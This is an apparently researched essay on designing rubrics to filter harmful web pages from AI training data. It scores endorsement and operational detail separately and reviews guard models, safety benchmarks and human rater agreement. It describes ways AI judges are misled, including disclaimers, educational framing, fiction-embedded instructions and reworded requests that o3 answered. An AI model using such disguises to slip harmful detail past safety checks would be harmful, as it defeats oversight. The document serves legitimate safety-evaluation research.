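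Two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, matched the results of flagging text with a list of sexual words at a kappa of about 0.5, although both are language models that could in principle consider context. Llama Guard matched the list less closely, at about 0.25. But the list and all three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people at least about one and a half times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people.

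Some newer systems include the missing exception in their written rules. The example rules for the guard model *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) list journalism about war, terrorism and crime as harmless, and also documenting hate or abuse for counterspeech. The exception would cover the mosque trial, but the experiments with changed safety definitions suggest that a model may not follow it consistently. Mendu and colleagues have released their test pages, so a developer could run a current model on them with and without the exception and score the reporting pages separately.

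## How can a rubric separate explanation from usable instructions?

The invented forum post praised a drug without helping anyone make it, while the manufacturing note explained how to make it without praise. A bomb-making manual in neutral prose can likewise be more dangerous than an angry rant in praise of bombers. A rater with only one scale has to weigh praise against instruction. Scoring the manual low for its mild tone would let it into the corpus, and scoring both the manual and the rant high would hide that they have different faults.

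Models can make the same mistake when they judge requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was blunter.

### Separate questions, with evidence

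A rubric can avoid this problem by covering subject, endorsement and operational detail in separate questions. The subject is a label from a fixed list, and a page may have more than one label. Endorsement and operational detail each get a score from 0 to 3.

| Score | Endorsement | Operational detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Explanation, reporting, criticism, warning or no position at all | Nothing on how to carry out the act, even if the page names it |
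| 1 | Jokes about the act, or partial excuses for it | The general approach only, so that a reader would still have to work out almost every step |
| 2 | The act appears justified, admirable or enjoyable | Specific facts that a reader could use, such as amounts or combinations, but not a whole procedure |
| 3 | Unreserved praise, or a call for readers to do the same | Enough to carry out the act without further research or expertise |

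The rater has to identify the passage that justifies any score above 0. This keeps a page from scoring high for detail just because it is about nerve gas, or high for endorsement just because the writer never condemns anything.

Collecting these passages creates a hazard, because a file of the most useful paragraphs from thousands of weapons pages would be easier for a bomb-maker to use than the pages themselves. Raters could record where each passage begins and ends instead of copying it. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators produce pictures that help people do harm, and it instructs its AI judges to keep the evidence brief and non-operational.

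The rater also needs to know which harmful act the detail would help with. In a chatbot test, the user's question indicates the act, but a web page has no such question, so the rubric has to name the act for each subject. For weapons, the act is making or using one. For drugs, the choice is less obvious. A drug-safety leaflet scores 0 for detail if the act is only manufacture, but its advice on amounts and combinations scores 2 if the act also includes taking a dangerous amount. The example below uses the wider definition.

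### Combining the scores

Suppose a developer has to decide what to do with four invented pages:

- a history of chemical warfare that covers the attacks, the injuries and the treaties that followed, but not how anyone made the gas
- a leaflet from a drug service that warns which drugs are dangerous together and in what amounts
- a post that calls the killers in a massacre heroes and urges others to copy them
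- a weapons manual in textbook prose, complete enough to follow

The last column of the table assumes that the developer removes weapons pages with a detail score of 2 or more, but drug pages only at 3.

| Page | Endorsement | Detail | Framing only | Average | Limit on detail by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of chemical warfare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Drug-safety leaflet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
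| Post praising a massacre | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Keep |
| Weapons manual | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Remove |

Scoring framing alone takes the least work, because raters answer only one question. But the history and the manual both score 0, so the developer has to keep both or lose both. The score also depends entirely on endorsement, and raters agreed least on glamorisation, the nearest item to it in TEMPOS.

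The leaflet's average is only half a point below the manual's. A cutoff between 1 and 1.5 would work for these four pages, but if a rater mistook the leaflet's friendly tone for a partial excuse and gave it 1 for endorsement, its average would also rise to 1.5. The post and the manual already have the same average, although a developer might want to rewrite the post and delete the manual.

Setting the detail limit by subject keeps the leaflet and removes the manual. A single limit of 3 would do the same, but it would also keep a weapons page that scored 2 because it left out one or two steps. A limit of 2 for every subject would remove that page, but also the leaflet.

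This rule has drawbacks. It ignores endorsement, so it keeps the post about the massacre unless the developer adds a second limit for praise. It also depends on the subject label. First-aid advice for farm workers exposed to a toxic gas could score 2, and the rule would remove it if a classifier labelled it as chemical weapons. A report explaining how inspectors detect illegal weapons production might also need enough technical detail to score 2. Someone also has to choose the limits and defend them. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark for national-security risks, shows one way to start, by assigning each kind of harm to a severity tier in advance. It places help with complex fraud or obtaining restricted materials in a lower tier than help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

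Multiplying the two scores would be worse than averaging them, because every one of the four pages has a 0 somewhere and would get a product of 0. Yuan and colleagues do multiply scores when they train models, with a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. This works because high scores are good on both scales. With scores for harm, a developer would have to reverse the scales first and compute (1 − e/3)(1 − d/3), where e is endorsement and d is detail. The history then gets 1, the leaflet 1/3, and the post and the manual 0. That is a reasonable ranking, but a weapons page with the leaflet's scores would also get 1/3, so the developer would still need to consider the subject.

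### When is information usable?

The closest thing to an industry standard is *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests chatbots in 12 categories of hazard. It comes from MLCommons, an association of companies and academic researchers. Under its definitions, an acceptable answer may describe violent crimes or contain information about them, but an unacceptable one will "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. An answer may likewise describe how people create weapons of mass destruction, as long as it does not enable anyone to do so. The standard is stricter for child sexual exploitation, where describing the abuse is itself unacceptable. AILuminate's single verdict does not distinguish between enabling a crime and endorsing it.

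Under the guidance for annotators, information passes if it is generic, high-level and "too indirect to be actionable", unless the user has shown malicious intent. It fails if it is obscure or secret, or if the chatbot has combined available facts into a plan of action. The criterion about combining facts matters most for a corpus, because every page was already public when the developer collected it. A manual made entirely from public facts can still deserve a 3, because its writer has found the facts and put them in order.

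OpenAI's rule for its own models depends on "meaningful facilitation", which Yuan and colleagues define as materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. The term covers procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas. The rule allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted help with stealing a car. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to people seeking information, is stricter. An answer fails if it leaves a harmful reader "measurably closer to their goal", even if it only names a substance precisely enough to narrow the search. The drug leaflet's list of dangerous combinations could easily fail that test. "Materially" gives raters more discretion than "measurably", so a developer who wants to keep harm-reduction pages should probably prefer it.

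Benchmarks often combine specificity (how precise the facts are) with completeness (how much of the procedure is included). One page might give an exact temperature and omit everything else, while another lists every stage too vaguely for anyone to follow. StrongREJECT, a 2024 scale that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) still uses, runs from 1 for no help to 5 for the most help possible. Levels 2 to 4 cover answers that are incomplete, vague, incorrect or hard to act on, so both pages could get a 3. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concentrates on completeness. Its levels include related text with no real information, text that would still require significant work from the reader, and text that a reader could use without further information or expertise. The top of the detail scale above follows the same idea.

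The number of specific details in a document is a poor measure of whether anyone could act on them. *Visibility Without Guidance* (2026) scored 182 public crisis notices in Lebanon by how many of five useful elements each contained. About 81% included a date or time, but only 19% included a clear instruction. A notice with a date, a place and a named group of people would score 3 out of 5 even if it contained no instructions. Similarly, a history of a bombing can be full of dates, quantities and street names without helping anyone carry out an attack.

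Some judges are misled by the way a text is presented. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 20 methods of scoring harmful chatbot answers in *HarmMetric Eval*. With one widely used prompt, GPT-4o gave an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 to answers that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped, although the prompt told it to treat such answers as safe. Llama Guard made the opposite mistake. It gave an average of only 0.082 to harmful answers presented as negative examples for education, almost the same as for completely safe answers. Requiring the judge to identify a usable passage should prevent the first mistake, because an empty promise contains no instructions. It may help less with the second, since a judge that accepts the educational excuse may not look for instructions.

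Yang and colleagues also require harmful content to be logically sound and effective. This makes sense for researchers testing whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, but raters of web pages can seldom check the chemistry, so it is safer for them to score a procedure as though it works.

### Do detailed rubrics work better than general ones?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested this with a system named DiagSafe. They extracted 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in several countries and turned them into 84 categories, each with rules about what is dangerous and what is permitted. A language model then wrote a separate rubric for each of 3,489 test prompts. Each rubric has four to six safety questions. Each question covers a single risk and has at least two exemptions, such as science education or a refusal. The judge answers each question Yes or No,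 quotes the evidence and records any exemption. A response is rated unsafe if any question gets a Yes without an exemption.

To check the method, three experts independently labelled 236 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, and the majority label became the reference. All three agreed on 97.9% of the answers. Three AI judges then labelled the same answers in three ways: with a short general instruction, with the rules for the category, and with the rubric for the particular prompt. The table shows how often each judge matched the experts.

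| Judge | General instruction | Category rules | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

With the prompt-level rubric, Hy3 matched the experts on 225 of the 236 answers, compared with 206 under the general instruction. Hy3 had also written the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two judges improved as well. Four specialised safety classifiers matched the experts 69% to 87% of the time.

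The category rules made almost no difference. With them, Hy3 and Qwen each got one fewer answer right, and DeepSeek got five more right. This is surprising, because the experts had read the same rules before labelling the answers and had not seen the rubrics. It is also discouraging for anyone scoring a corpus, because a developer can write rules for 84 categories but not a 4,000-character rubric for each of several billion pages.

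The result is harder to interpret because the answer format changed along with the instructions. Judges had to reply with a single word under the general instruction and the category rules, but with the rubric they answered several narrow questions and gave evidence and reasons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the format, and category rules might work much better as a list of narrow questions with quoted evidence. Li and colleagues did not test that combination, which is the one a developer could afford to use on web pages.

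Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that separate checks would help. They replaced one general question about whether an image was unsafe with checks for its content, the harm and how the picture supported that harm, plus an exception for harmless context. These checks applied to broad types of image, so nobody had to write new ones for each picture. The share of harmful images that GPT-5.4 caught rose from 62.6% to 90.8%, and it flagged none of 200 harmless ones. But eight of the ten methods in the comparison also flagged none, so the harmless images were probably too easy to show how the checks would treat a borderline educational page.

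DiagSafe also raised agreement between pairs of judges (kappa) from 0.56–0.77 under the general instruction to 0.83–0.86 with the rubrics. That figure means little without human labels, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that AI judges can agree more with one another without measurably changing their agreement with human experts. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with the experts did not measurably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Simply splitting the original rubric into a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges on two of the three datasets. The stronger evidence for DiagSafe is therefore its match with the experts, even though that rests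 on only 236 answers.

Scoring the questions separately also shows why an answer failed. One DiagSafe prompt requested a charming, humorous account of an inhalant, including how to make it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasure without enough warning but gave no production steps. GLM-5.2 included the steps as well, and MiniMax-M3 added ways to obtain the drug. All three answers would get the same safe-or-unsafe label, but the item scores show that the first failed mostly by endorsing the drug.

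### Long and mixed documents

SafeLM's developers ran the smaller of their two classifiers on long pages in chunks and kept the highest chunk score. This works better for operational detail than for endorsement. A procedure is usable wherever it appears, so one chunk with a score of 3 should count even among a hundred harmless ones. Endorsement depends more on the surrounding text. A forty-page history of a massacre might reprint two pages of the killer's manifesto and then refute it. The chunk with the manifesto would score 3 for endorsement, so the whole history would also score 3 under the maximum rule, although someone who read all forty pages would give it 0.

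The highest chunk score for detail can also be too low for the whole document. If a manual lists its materials in one chunk and its steps in another, each chunk may score 2 although the document deserves a 3.

Long documents also get more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless document of n chunks gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5 chunks and 39% for 50. Books and long reports, often the most carefully written documents in a corpus, would be wrongly flagged the most.

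Averaging the chunks avoids this but makes instructions easy to hide. If one chunk of forty scores 3 and the rest score 0, the document averages 0.075. Judging a document by most of its content has the same weakness. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) labels advice to victims of technology-facilitated abuse by whether most of the technical guidance includes steps they could follow. That is a sensible way to judge whether a victim can use the advice, but it would miss two pages of weapon-making instructions in a long hobby manual. Zhu and colleagues tell their judges not to lower the score of a harmful component because the rest of the image is safe, and the same rule suits operational detail in text.

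A developer could use the chunks only to find passages worth checking. A stronger model would then read all the flagged passages together to score detail, and read them with the title, the introduction and the surrounding pages to score endorsement. This takes more computation for each flagged document, but most documents would not reach that stage. The method would still miss a procedure if the first classifier rated each part harmless on its own.

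### Disclaimers and disguises

Some rubrics make it easy to disguise instructions with a disclaimer. Under AILuminate, medical, legal, financial and electoral advice passes if a suitable disclaimer appears anywhere in the answer, and annotators do not check whether the advice is accurate. This may be a tolerable shortcut for ordinary advice, but a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only" would not make a weapons manual any less usable.

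Several recent scoring guides rule this out. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a disclaimer does not lower the harm score, and an alarming topic does not raise it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts any usable harmful help as compliance, even with a warning, but separately records whether the answer acknowledged the harm. This fits the two scales above, where a sincere warning can affect the endorsement score but no warning should reduce the detail score while the instructions remain.

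*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) checked whether cautious answers from its models contained usable detail. It scored refusal and specificity separately and found no actionable content, by its main threshold, in any answer classified as a refusal. But the same AI grader gave both scores, so if it was misled by a polite refusal, it could have missed the detail too. Using a different rater for each score would reduce that risk.

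Raters can test a disclaimer by imagining the page without it. If the procedure is still there, the detail score should stay the same. The warnings in the drug leaflet are different because removing them would make the page more dangerous for people who use drugs.

Fiction, translation exercises and text presented as a bad example can also contain working instructions. AILuminate lets a character in a story encourage a robbery. That exception is sensible for endorsement, since the writer may not share the character's opinion, but it should not extend to working recipes in the dialogue. DiagSafe adds a question about hidden instructions only when the user's prompt clearly relies on this kind of disguise. A web page has no prompt to check, so a corpus rubric would need to include the question for every page.

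## Do human raters agree on framing as well as on subject?

Separate scores for endorsement and operational detail are useful only if raters give the same page similar scores. When raters used TEMPOS on suicide coverage, they agreed well on whether an article described a method but poorly on whether it glamorised the death. Studies of drugs and guns show a similar but usually smaller gap. Very few studies measured agreement on subject and on framing separately.

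### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pages to which two raters give the same label. Chance alone can make it high when one label is much more common than the others, as with glamorisation in TEMPOS. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. Pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of pages the first rater gave that label multiplied by the share the second rater gave it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform* (2026) applies this formula to labels for drug-related terms in forum posts. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

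Suppose two raters sort 100 invented pages into the three classes that Mendu and colleagues use.

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: topical | Second rater: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| First rater: topical | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| First rater: toxic | 0 | 7 | 15 |

The raters agree on 85 pages, so observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.27 + 0.22 × 0.23, or about 0.376. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376), or about 0.76, which most researchers would consider good.

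Leaving out the 50 safe pages lowers kappa to about 0.39. The raters agree on 35 of the 50 sensitive pages, so Pₒ is 0.70, and chance agreement is 0.56 × 0.54 + 0.44 × 0.46, or about 0.505. If the raters only had to separate safe pages from sensitive ones, they would have agreed every time and kappa would be 1. The overall kappa of 0.76 therefore combines perfect agreement on subject with weak agreement on framing.

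Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement expected from pooling all the raters' labels and reassigning them at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped pages. Researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others.

That last choice can change the result considerably. For the 100 invented pages, alpha is 0.76 if every disagreement counts the same. If safe, topical and toxic are scored 0, 1 and 2, and each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the labels, alpha rises to 0.89 for the same labels. It rises because the raters never confused safe with toxic, the disagreement that now counts most. On the 50 sensitive pages alone, alpha is 0.40 by either method.

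The same raw agreement can also give very different kappas. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the two students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85% of their decisions, as in the invented case, but their kappa was only 0.46. They had two options and kept most of the sentences, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 72%.

Researchers often describe agreement scores with adjectives, but they use different cutoffs. *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) treats a kappa above 0.60 as "substantial" and one above 0.80 as "almost perfect". *Online Illicit Drug Distribution in the Thai Language on X* calls an alpha from 0.667 to 0.80 "moderate" and reserves "substantial" for anything higher. A score of 0.77 could be called "substantial" or "moderate", so the number and what the raters had to distinguish are more informative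 than the adjective.

### The 491 test pages

The most direct evidence on whole web pages comes from Mendu and colleagues, who had two in-house experts independently label the 491 test pages of the Topical and Toxic Prompt. The experts' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. Each had more than five years' experience of assessing such material. The team analysed their agreement before discussing the disputed pages and refining the guidelines.

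The order of that account suggests that 0.77 was calculated from the independent labels, but the paper does not say so. If the team calculated it after the discussions, it overstates how well two new raters would agree. The paper also does not say whether confusing safe with toxic counted as a worse disagreement than confusing topical with toxic.

The figure shows that two experienced people with shared guidelines can apply the whole scheme far more consistently than chance, even to a sample with many difficult pages. But it doesn't measure how well they separated topical pages from toxic ones.

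Across the five categories of harm, the test set has 211 topical labels and 167 toxic ones. If no page had more than one of these labels, 113 pages were safe in every category. With those proportions, and with all disagreements counting equally, an alpha of 0.77 means the experts disagreed on about 73 pages. Kappa for framing alone would be about 0.61 if all of those disagreements were between topical and toxic, and 1 if none were.

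The team may instead have calculated alpha from all five category labels on each page, or 2,455 labels. About 85% of those were safe, so the same alpha would allow about 154 disagreements. If all of these disagreements concerned framing, kappa for framing would be about 0.18. This is an extreme case, since the experts must sometimes have disagreed about whether a page touched on a harmful subject. But an alpha of 0.77 is compatible with anything from poor to perfect agreement on framing.

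Answering this question would require each expert's separate labels, not just one final label per page. Mendu and colleagues share the test set on GitHub, but their paper does not mention releasing the separate labels. Even with both sets of labels, the results for individual categories would be imprecise. The illegal activities category, for example, has 29 topical pages and 21 toxic ones. For a sample of 50 pages like the one in the invented case, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.39 is about 0.14 to 0.65.

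The missing figure also makes it harder to judge the classifiers. Suppose the first rater in the invented case were a classifier and the second rater's labels were the answer key. The first rater labelled 22 pages toxic, 15 of them correctly, and found 15 of the 23 toxic pages, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The prompt got the same score on hate and violence. It may be about as accurate as a second expert or much worse, but readers can't tell which without knowing how well the two experts agreed in that category.

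### Web pages scored for stance

Another dataset, *HarmURLBench*, pairs each of 1,405 real web pages with a harmful request that somebody might make to a chatbot. GPT-4 gave every page two scores from 1 to 5, one for subject (its relevance to the request) and one for stance. To check the scores, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, had two graduate students independently rescore 300 of the pages without seeing GPT-4's scores.

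The students' kappa was 0.83 for relevance and 0.77 for stance. In this version of kappa, a difference of one level counts a sixteenth as much as a difference of four. Kappa between GPT-4 and one of the students was 0.81 for relevance and 0.72 for stance, a slightly larger gap.

The sample probably made the gap between the students' agreement on subject and their agreement on stance look smaller than it would be on ordinary pages. Kappa tends to be higher when the texts cover the whole scale. The sample had 60 pages at each level of stance, from strong opposition to full assistance, which gave the students many clear cases. But every page had already scored at least 3 for relevance, so they mostly had to make narrow distinctions about subject. Nawal and colleagues also removed clearly ambiguous pages, which may have raised both figures.

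The stance score also combines framing with how much harmful content a page provides. In the dataset's description, 3 is for neutral, informational pages and 5 is for pages that strongly enable the act. But GPT-4's instructions were to consider how fully the page would satisfy the harmful request, with 5 for a page that provides everything. A weapons manual in neutral prose could get a 3 under the description and a 5 under the instructions. The students mostly disagreed by only one level, often on pages that warned against an act but still contained operational detail. They could have recorded both the warning and the detail if endorsement and detail had separate scores.

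### Drugs

The best comparison for drugs comes from forums where people discuss recreational use. McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, analysed 11,223 posts about three prescription opioids. Trained coders first decided whether a post was about abusing the drug and, if so, whether it endorsed the product, discouraged its use, did some of both or was unclear. Two coders read 20% of the posts, and neither knew which ones the other would read.

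Kappa was 0.87 for whether a post was about abuse and 0.72 for whether it endorsed or discouraged abuse. The team reported separate figures for each drug before and after August 2010, when a new version of OxyContin went on sale. In all six cases, agreement was higher on subject than on framing, by 0.10 to 0.15. Because the gap is consistent, it is unlikely to be due to one product or period.

The figure of 0.72 covers only posts that the coders had classed as about abuse, so easy decisions about irrelevant posts cannot inflate it. This makes it comparable to the kappa of 0.39 for the sensitive pages in the invented case. It is encouraging evidence that trained people can label endorsement fairly consistently, at least in forum posts about a named product.

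However, endorsing a product is not quite the same as endorsing drug abuse. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin and employed some of the study's authors, had designed the new tablets to be harder to crush or dissolve. A user who complained about the new tablets and recommended a different opioid would presumably count as discouraging OxyContin, but a rubric for a pretraining corpus should not treat that post as a warning about drugs.

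McNaughton and colleagues also looked for operational detail, specifically "recipes" for getting around the new tablets' protection. They found 825 posts that discussed recipes and sorted the recipes into 37 types by their basic steps, regardless of wording or format. But a single coder did this part, so it provides no evidence that two people would agree on what counts as a recipe.

Other studies confirm that people can recognise drugs as a subject even when writers disguise it. For *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025), two annotators from a cybersecurity company looked for drug slang in 1,000 sentences from each of two forums. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87.

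Results are less consistent when raters have to interpret a writer's own experience. In *How Motivations for Using Buprenorphine Products Differ From Using Opioid Analgesics*, two coders who identified why forum members took opioids reached an overall kappa of 0.85. In *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023), four experts reached only 0.46 on a first batch of Reddit posts, and two of them reached 0.62 on a second. Trained novices then labelled 2,250 posts with a kappa of 0.47. The team dropped the 164 posts that had no majority label, which removed some of the cases most useful for testing a classifier.

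Research on promotion rarely tests whether raters can tell it from a warning, which is the distinction a developer needs. *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand* reports kappas of 0.75 to 0.80 between two coders who read 645 posts, for labels that included the type of drug and the psychological cues in the sales pitch. Agreement was good and not obviously lower for the more interpretive labels, but the posts were all marketing, so the coders never had to separate advertisements from warnings. *Exploring Substance Use Tweets of Youth in the United States* did include anti-drug messages, and its three student coders reached 0.80 on 249 tweets. That figure pools all the themes and topics, so agreement on the anti-drug messages could have been higher or lower.

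None of these studies gives a separate agreement figure for harm reduction. No published study appears to measure how often people confuse harm-reduction advice with promotion of drug use, although a filter is especially likely to get a page like the clinic's leaflet wrong.

Raters can show almost no agreement when asked a general question about severity. In *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016), annotators rated excerpts on a scale from no inappropriate content to graphic or disturbing material. Fleiss' kappa was 0.17 for violence, 0.13 for sexual content and 0.01 for substance abuse. This question is closer to SafeLM's six-level scale than to a question about endorsement, and the low agreement suggests that a developer should check human agreement before trusting such a scale.

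### Violence

For violence, the most important distinction is between reporting an attack and praising it or calling for another. *Beyond the pale* (2026), an audit of extremist text in language models' training data, has categories suited to this distinction. They separate news articles from extremist narratives and include a further code for violent right-wing narratives. A text counted as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist figures or authors, or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. The coding involved three close readings on different days, which can catch careless mistakes but cannot show whether a second person would make the same decisions.

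Scales of radicalisation often leave out reporting. The one in *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) runs from no radicalisation, through expressing radical views and sharing propaganda, to calling for violence. It has no level for a news report that quotes a terrorist's speech. Raters could give such a report the lowest level because the reporter endorses nothing, or a higher one because the page reproduces propaganda. High agreement on this scale would not show that raters can recognise reporting, because they could all choose the same level for the wrong reason.

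Agreement is low even when raters know that a passage is extreme. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), annotators searched online for extreme speech and gave each passage one of three labels. A second annotator labelled the text without seeing the first label. Kappa was 0.23 and alpha was 0.24. Like the 50 sensitive pages in the invented case, this set had no ordinary passages to raise the scores.

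*HarmPot* (2024) had three annotators judge how much offline harm a social media post could cause, which is close to judging incitement. Agreement was 0.25 in a first round of about 500 items and 0.53 in a second round, after the team revised its categories and guidelines. The team then stopped trying to raise agreement and decided to publish each annotator's labels separately, so that later researchers can do calculations that a single final label would prevent.

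*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports agreement on both hate and other kinds of content in the same tweets. Averaged across languages, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 (range 0.36 to 0.65) for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. It was 0.71 for adult content, which people can usually recognise at once, but only 0.25 for scams. Annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time on both. Scams were rare, which lowers kappa, as it did for glamorisation in TEMPOS, but they were also harder to label consistently. Subject is therefore not always easier to label than framing.

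None of these studies measured how well people separate reports of violence from incitement or glorification. The test set from Mendu and colleagues could help, since it has 59 topical and 43 toxic pages on hate and violence, but its published alpha is for all categories combined.

### Weapons

Research on weapons mostly concerns US news coverage of guns, and its "frames" are not the kind of framing a safety rubric needs. The Gun Violence Frame Corpus contains 2,990 news headlines. According to *Decoding News Narratives* (2024), 2,616 of them are about American gun violence and are labeled with the story's main angle, such as public opinion. In 319 cases, a second label marks another angle.

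The headline "It's Time to Hand the Mic to Gun Owners" is labelled as being about public opinion and the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the US. Neither label records whether the writer supports gun ownership, and neither could distinguish praise for a gunman from a report of his trial. Even perfect agreement on these labels would not show that raters can recognise endorsement.

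*Detecting Frames in News Headlines and Lead Images* (2024) added labels for the pictures that accompany the stories. Coders reached an alpha of 0.88 on the subject of an image and 0.75 on whether it fitted the angle of the headline. Alpha for race or ethnicity was only 0.64, although the coders agreed on 91% of the images. The team required either agreement above 90% or an alpha above 0.70, so this label passed on raw agreement alone. That 91% is much less impressive than it sounds, because chance would have produced agreement of about 75%.

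Agreement on broader news frames is lower. Reliability was 0.60 for the Media Frames Corpus, which sorts American news into broad categories such as politics and economics. Critics quoted in *Decoding News Narratives* object that these categories confuse topics with frames. For *Framing the News* (2023), two researchers chose the main frame of 50 headlines from options such as conflict, morality and human interest. Their reliability was 0.58, then 0.66 after they discussed their differences. Each then labelled 893 headlines alone, so the only check on the dataset's quality was the comparison of those 50 headlines.

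No published study appears to report how well people agree on whether a page about weapons contains usable instructions. The stance scores in *HarmURLBench* partly reflect this, but the published figures combine all its harmful requests. For many developers, instructions are the strongest reason to remove a weapons page, so the lack of evidence matters more here than it would for tone.

### Subject and framing in the same study

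Comparing a subject score from one study with a framing score from another is unreliable, because the texts, the raters and their training all differ. Comparisons within one study avoid most of this problem. *DisaBench* (2026) adds such a comparison for a subject other than drugs, violence and weapons. Its annotators labelled prompts about disability, and agreed much more on the type of disability than on whether a prompt was harmful. Alpha fell to between 0.43 and 0.56 for the severity of the harm.

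| Material | Subject question | Agreement | Framing or harm question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid forum posts | Is the post about abuse? | 0.87 | Does it endorse or discourage the product? | 0.72 |
| Web pages paired with harmful requests | How relevant is the page? | 0.83 | Does it oppose or enable the act? | 0.77 |
| Pictures with gun-violence news | What is the subject of the picture? | 0.88 | Does the picture fit the story's angle? | 0.75 |
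| Prompts about disability | Which type of disability? | 0.86 | Is the prompt harmful? | 0.63 |

Agreement on subject is higher than agreement on framing in every row, by 0.06 to 0.23. The rows use different versions of kappa and alpha, so the gaps are not directly comparable across rows. The opioid posts are the strongest evidence, because the coders judged endorsement only after settling the subject and the gap appeared for every product. The gun-violence pictures are the weakest, because a picture can fit a story's angle without expressing approval of anything.

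Some of the difference may come from the number of answer options rather than from framing itself. The opioid coders had two options for subject and four for endorsement, so they had more ways to disagree about endorsement. A yes/no question about endorsement might have produced a higher kappa, but coders would have had to label mixed and unclear posts as one or the other.

*DisaBench* also shows that raters can agree on which harms are worse without agreeing on what counts as harmful. Their median ratings for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. When they labelled chatbot answers simply as harmful or safe, their average kappa was 0.31, and a fifth person who settled 143 disputes called 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe. A developer setting a cutoff for removing pages would face the same difficulty, because raters who agree on which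 of two pages is worse may still disagree about whether to remove either.

A direct test on web pages need not be very large. Two raters could label pages already known to concern one subject, and the researchers could publish both sets of labels with separate kappas for endorsement and operational detail. If the raters agreed about as often as in the invented case, roughly 330 pages on each subject would be enough to estimate kappa to within 0.1.

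## Why do raters disagree about framing, and what reduces disagreement?

Some disagreement between raters comes from simple errors, such as overlooking a sentence. The rest has four main causes: missing information about where a page came from, vague criteria, pages that mix several kinds of framing, and raters' different views about what is acceptable.

### Missing context

Scraped text often lacks its author, site or date. Suppose a page is an old advertisement recommending heroin for coughs. A rater who knew it came from a medical museum's website would treat it as a historical document, but one with only the text has to guess whether somebody is promoting heroin now.

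Context rarely changes whether a comment seems toxic. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of annotators labeled 250 Wikipedia discussion comments with the surrounding conversation visible, and another group labeled the same comments without it. The groups' overall labels differed on only 13 comments.

Context seems to matter much more for framing. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), crowd workers sorted replies into hate, counter-hate and neutral. Of the replies they labelled counter-hate when they could see the comment being answered, 26% got the same label when they couldn't, 55% became neutral and 19% became hate. Some of those changes are probably ordinary inconsistency between raters. Articles contain more of their own context than replies do, so the problem is likely to be worst for forum threads that a scraper has split into separate posts.

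### Vague criteria

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed fairly well on whether a text was about taxes (alpha 0.75), but slightly less than would be expected by chance on whether it used "emotive rhetoric".

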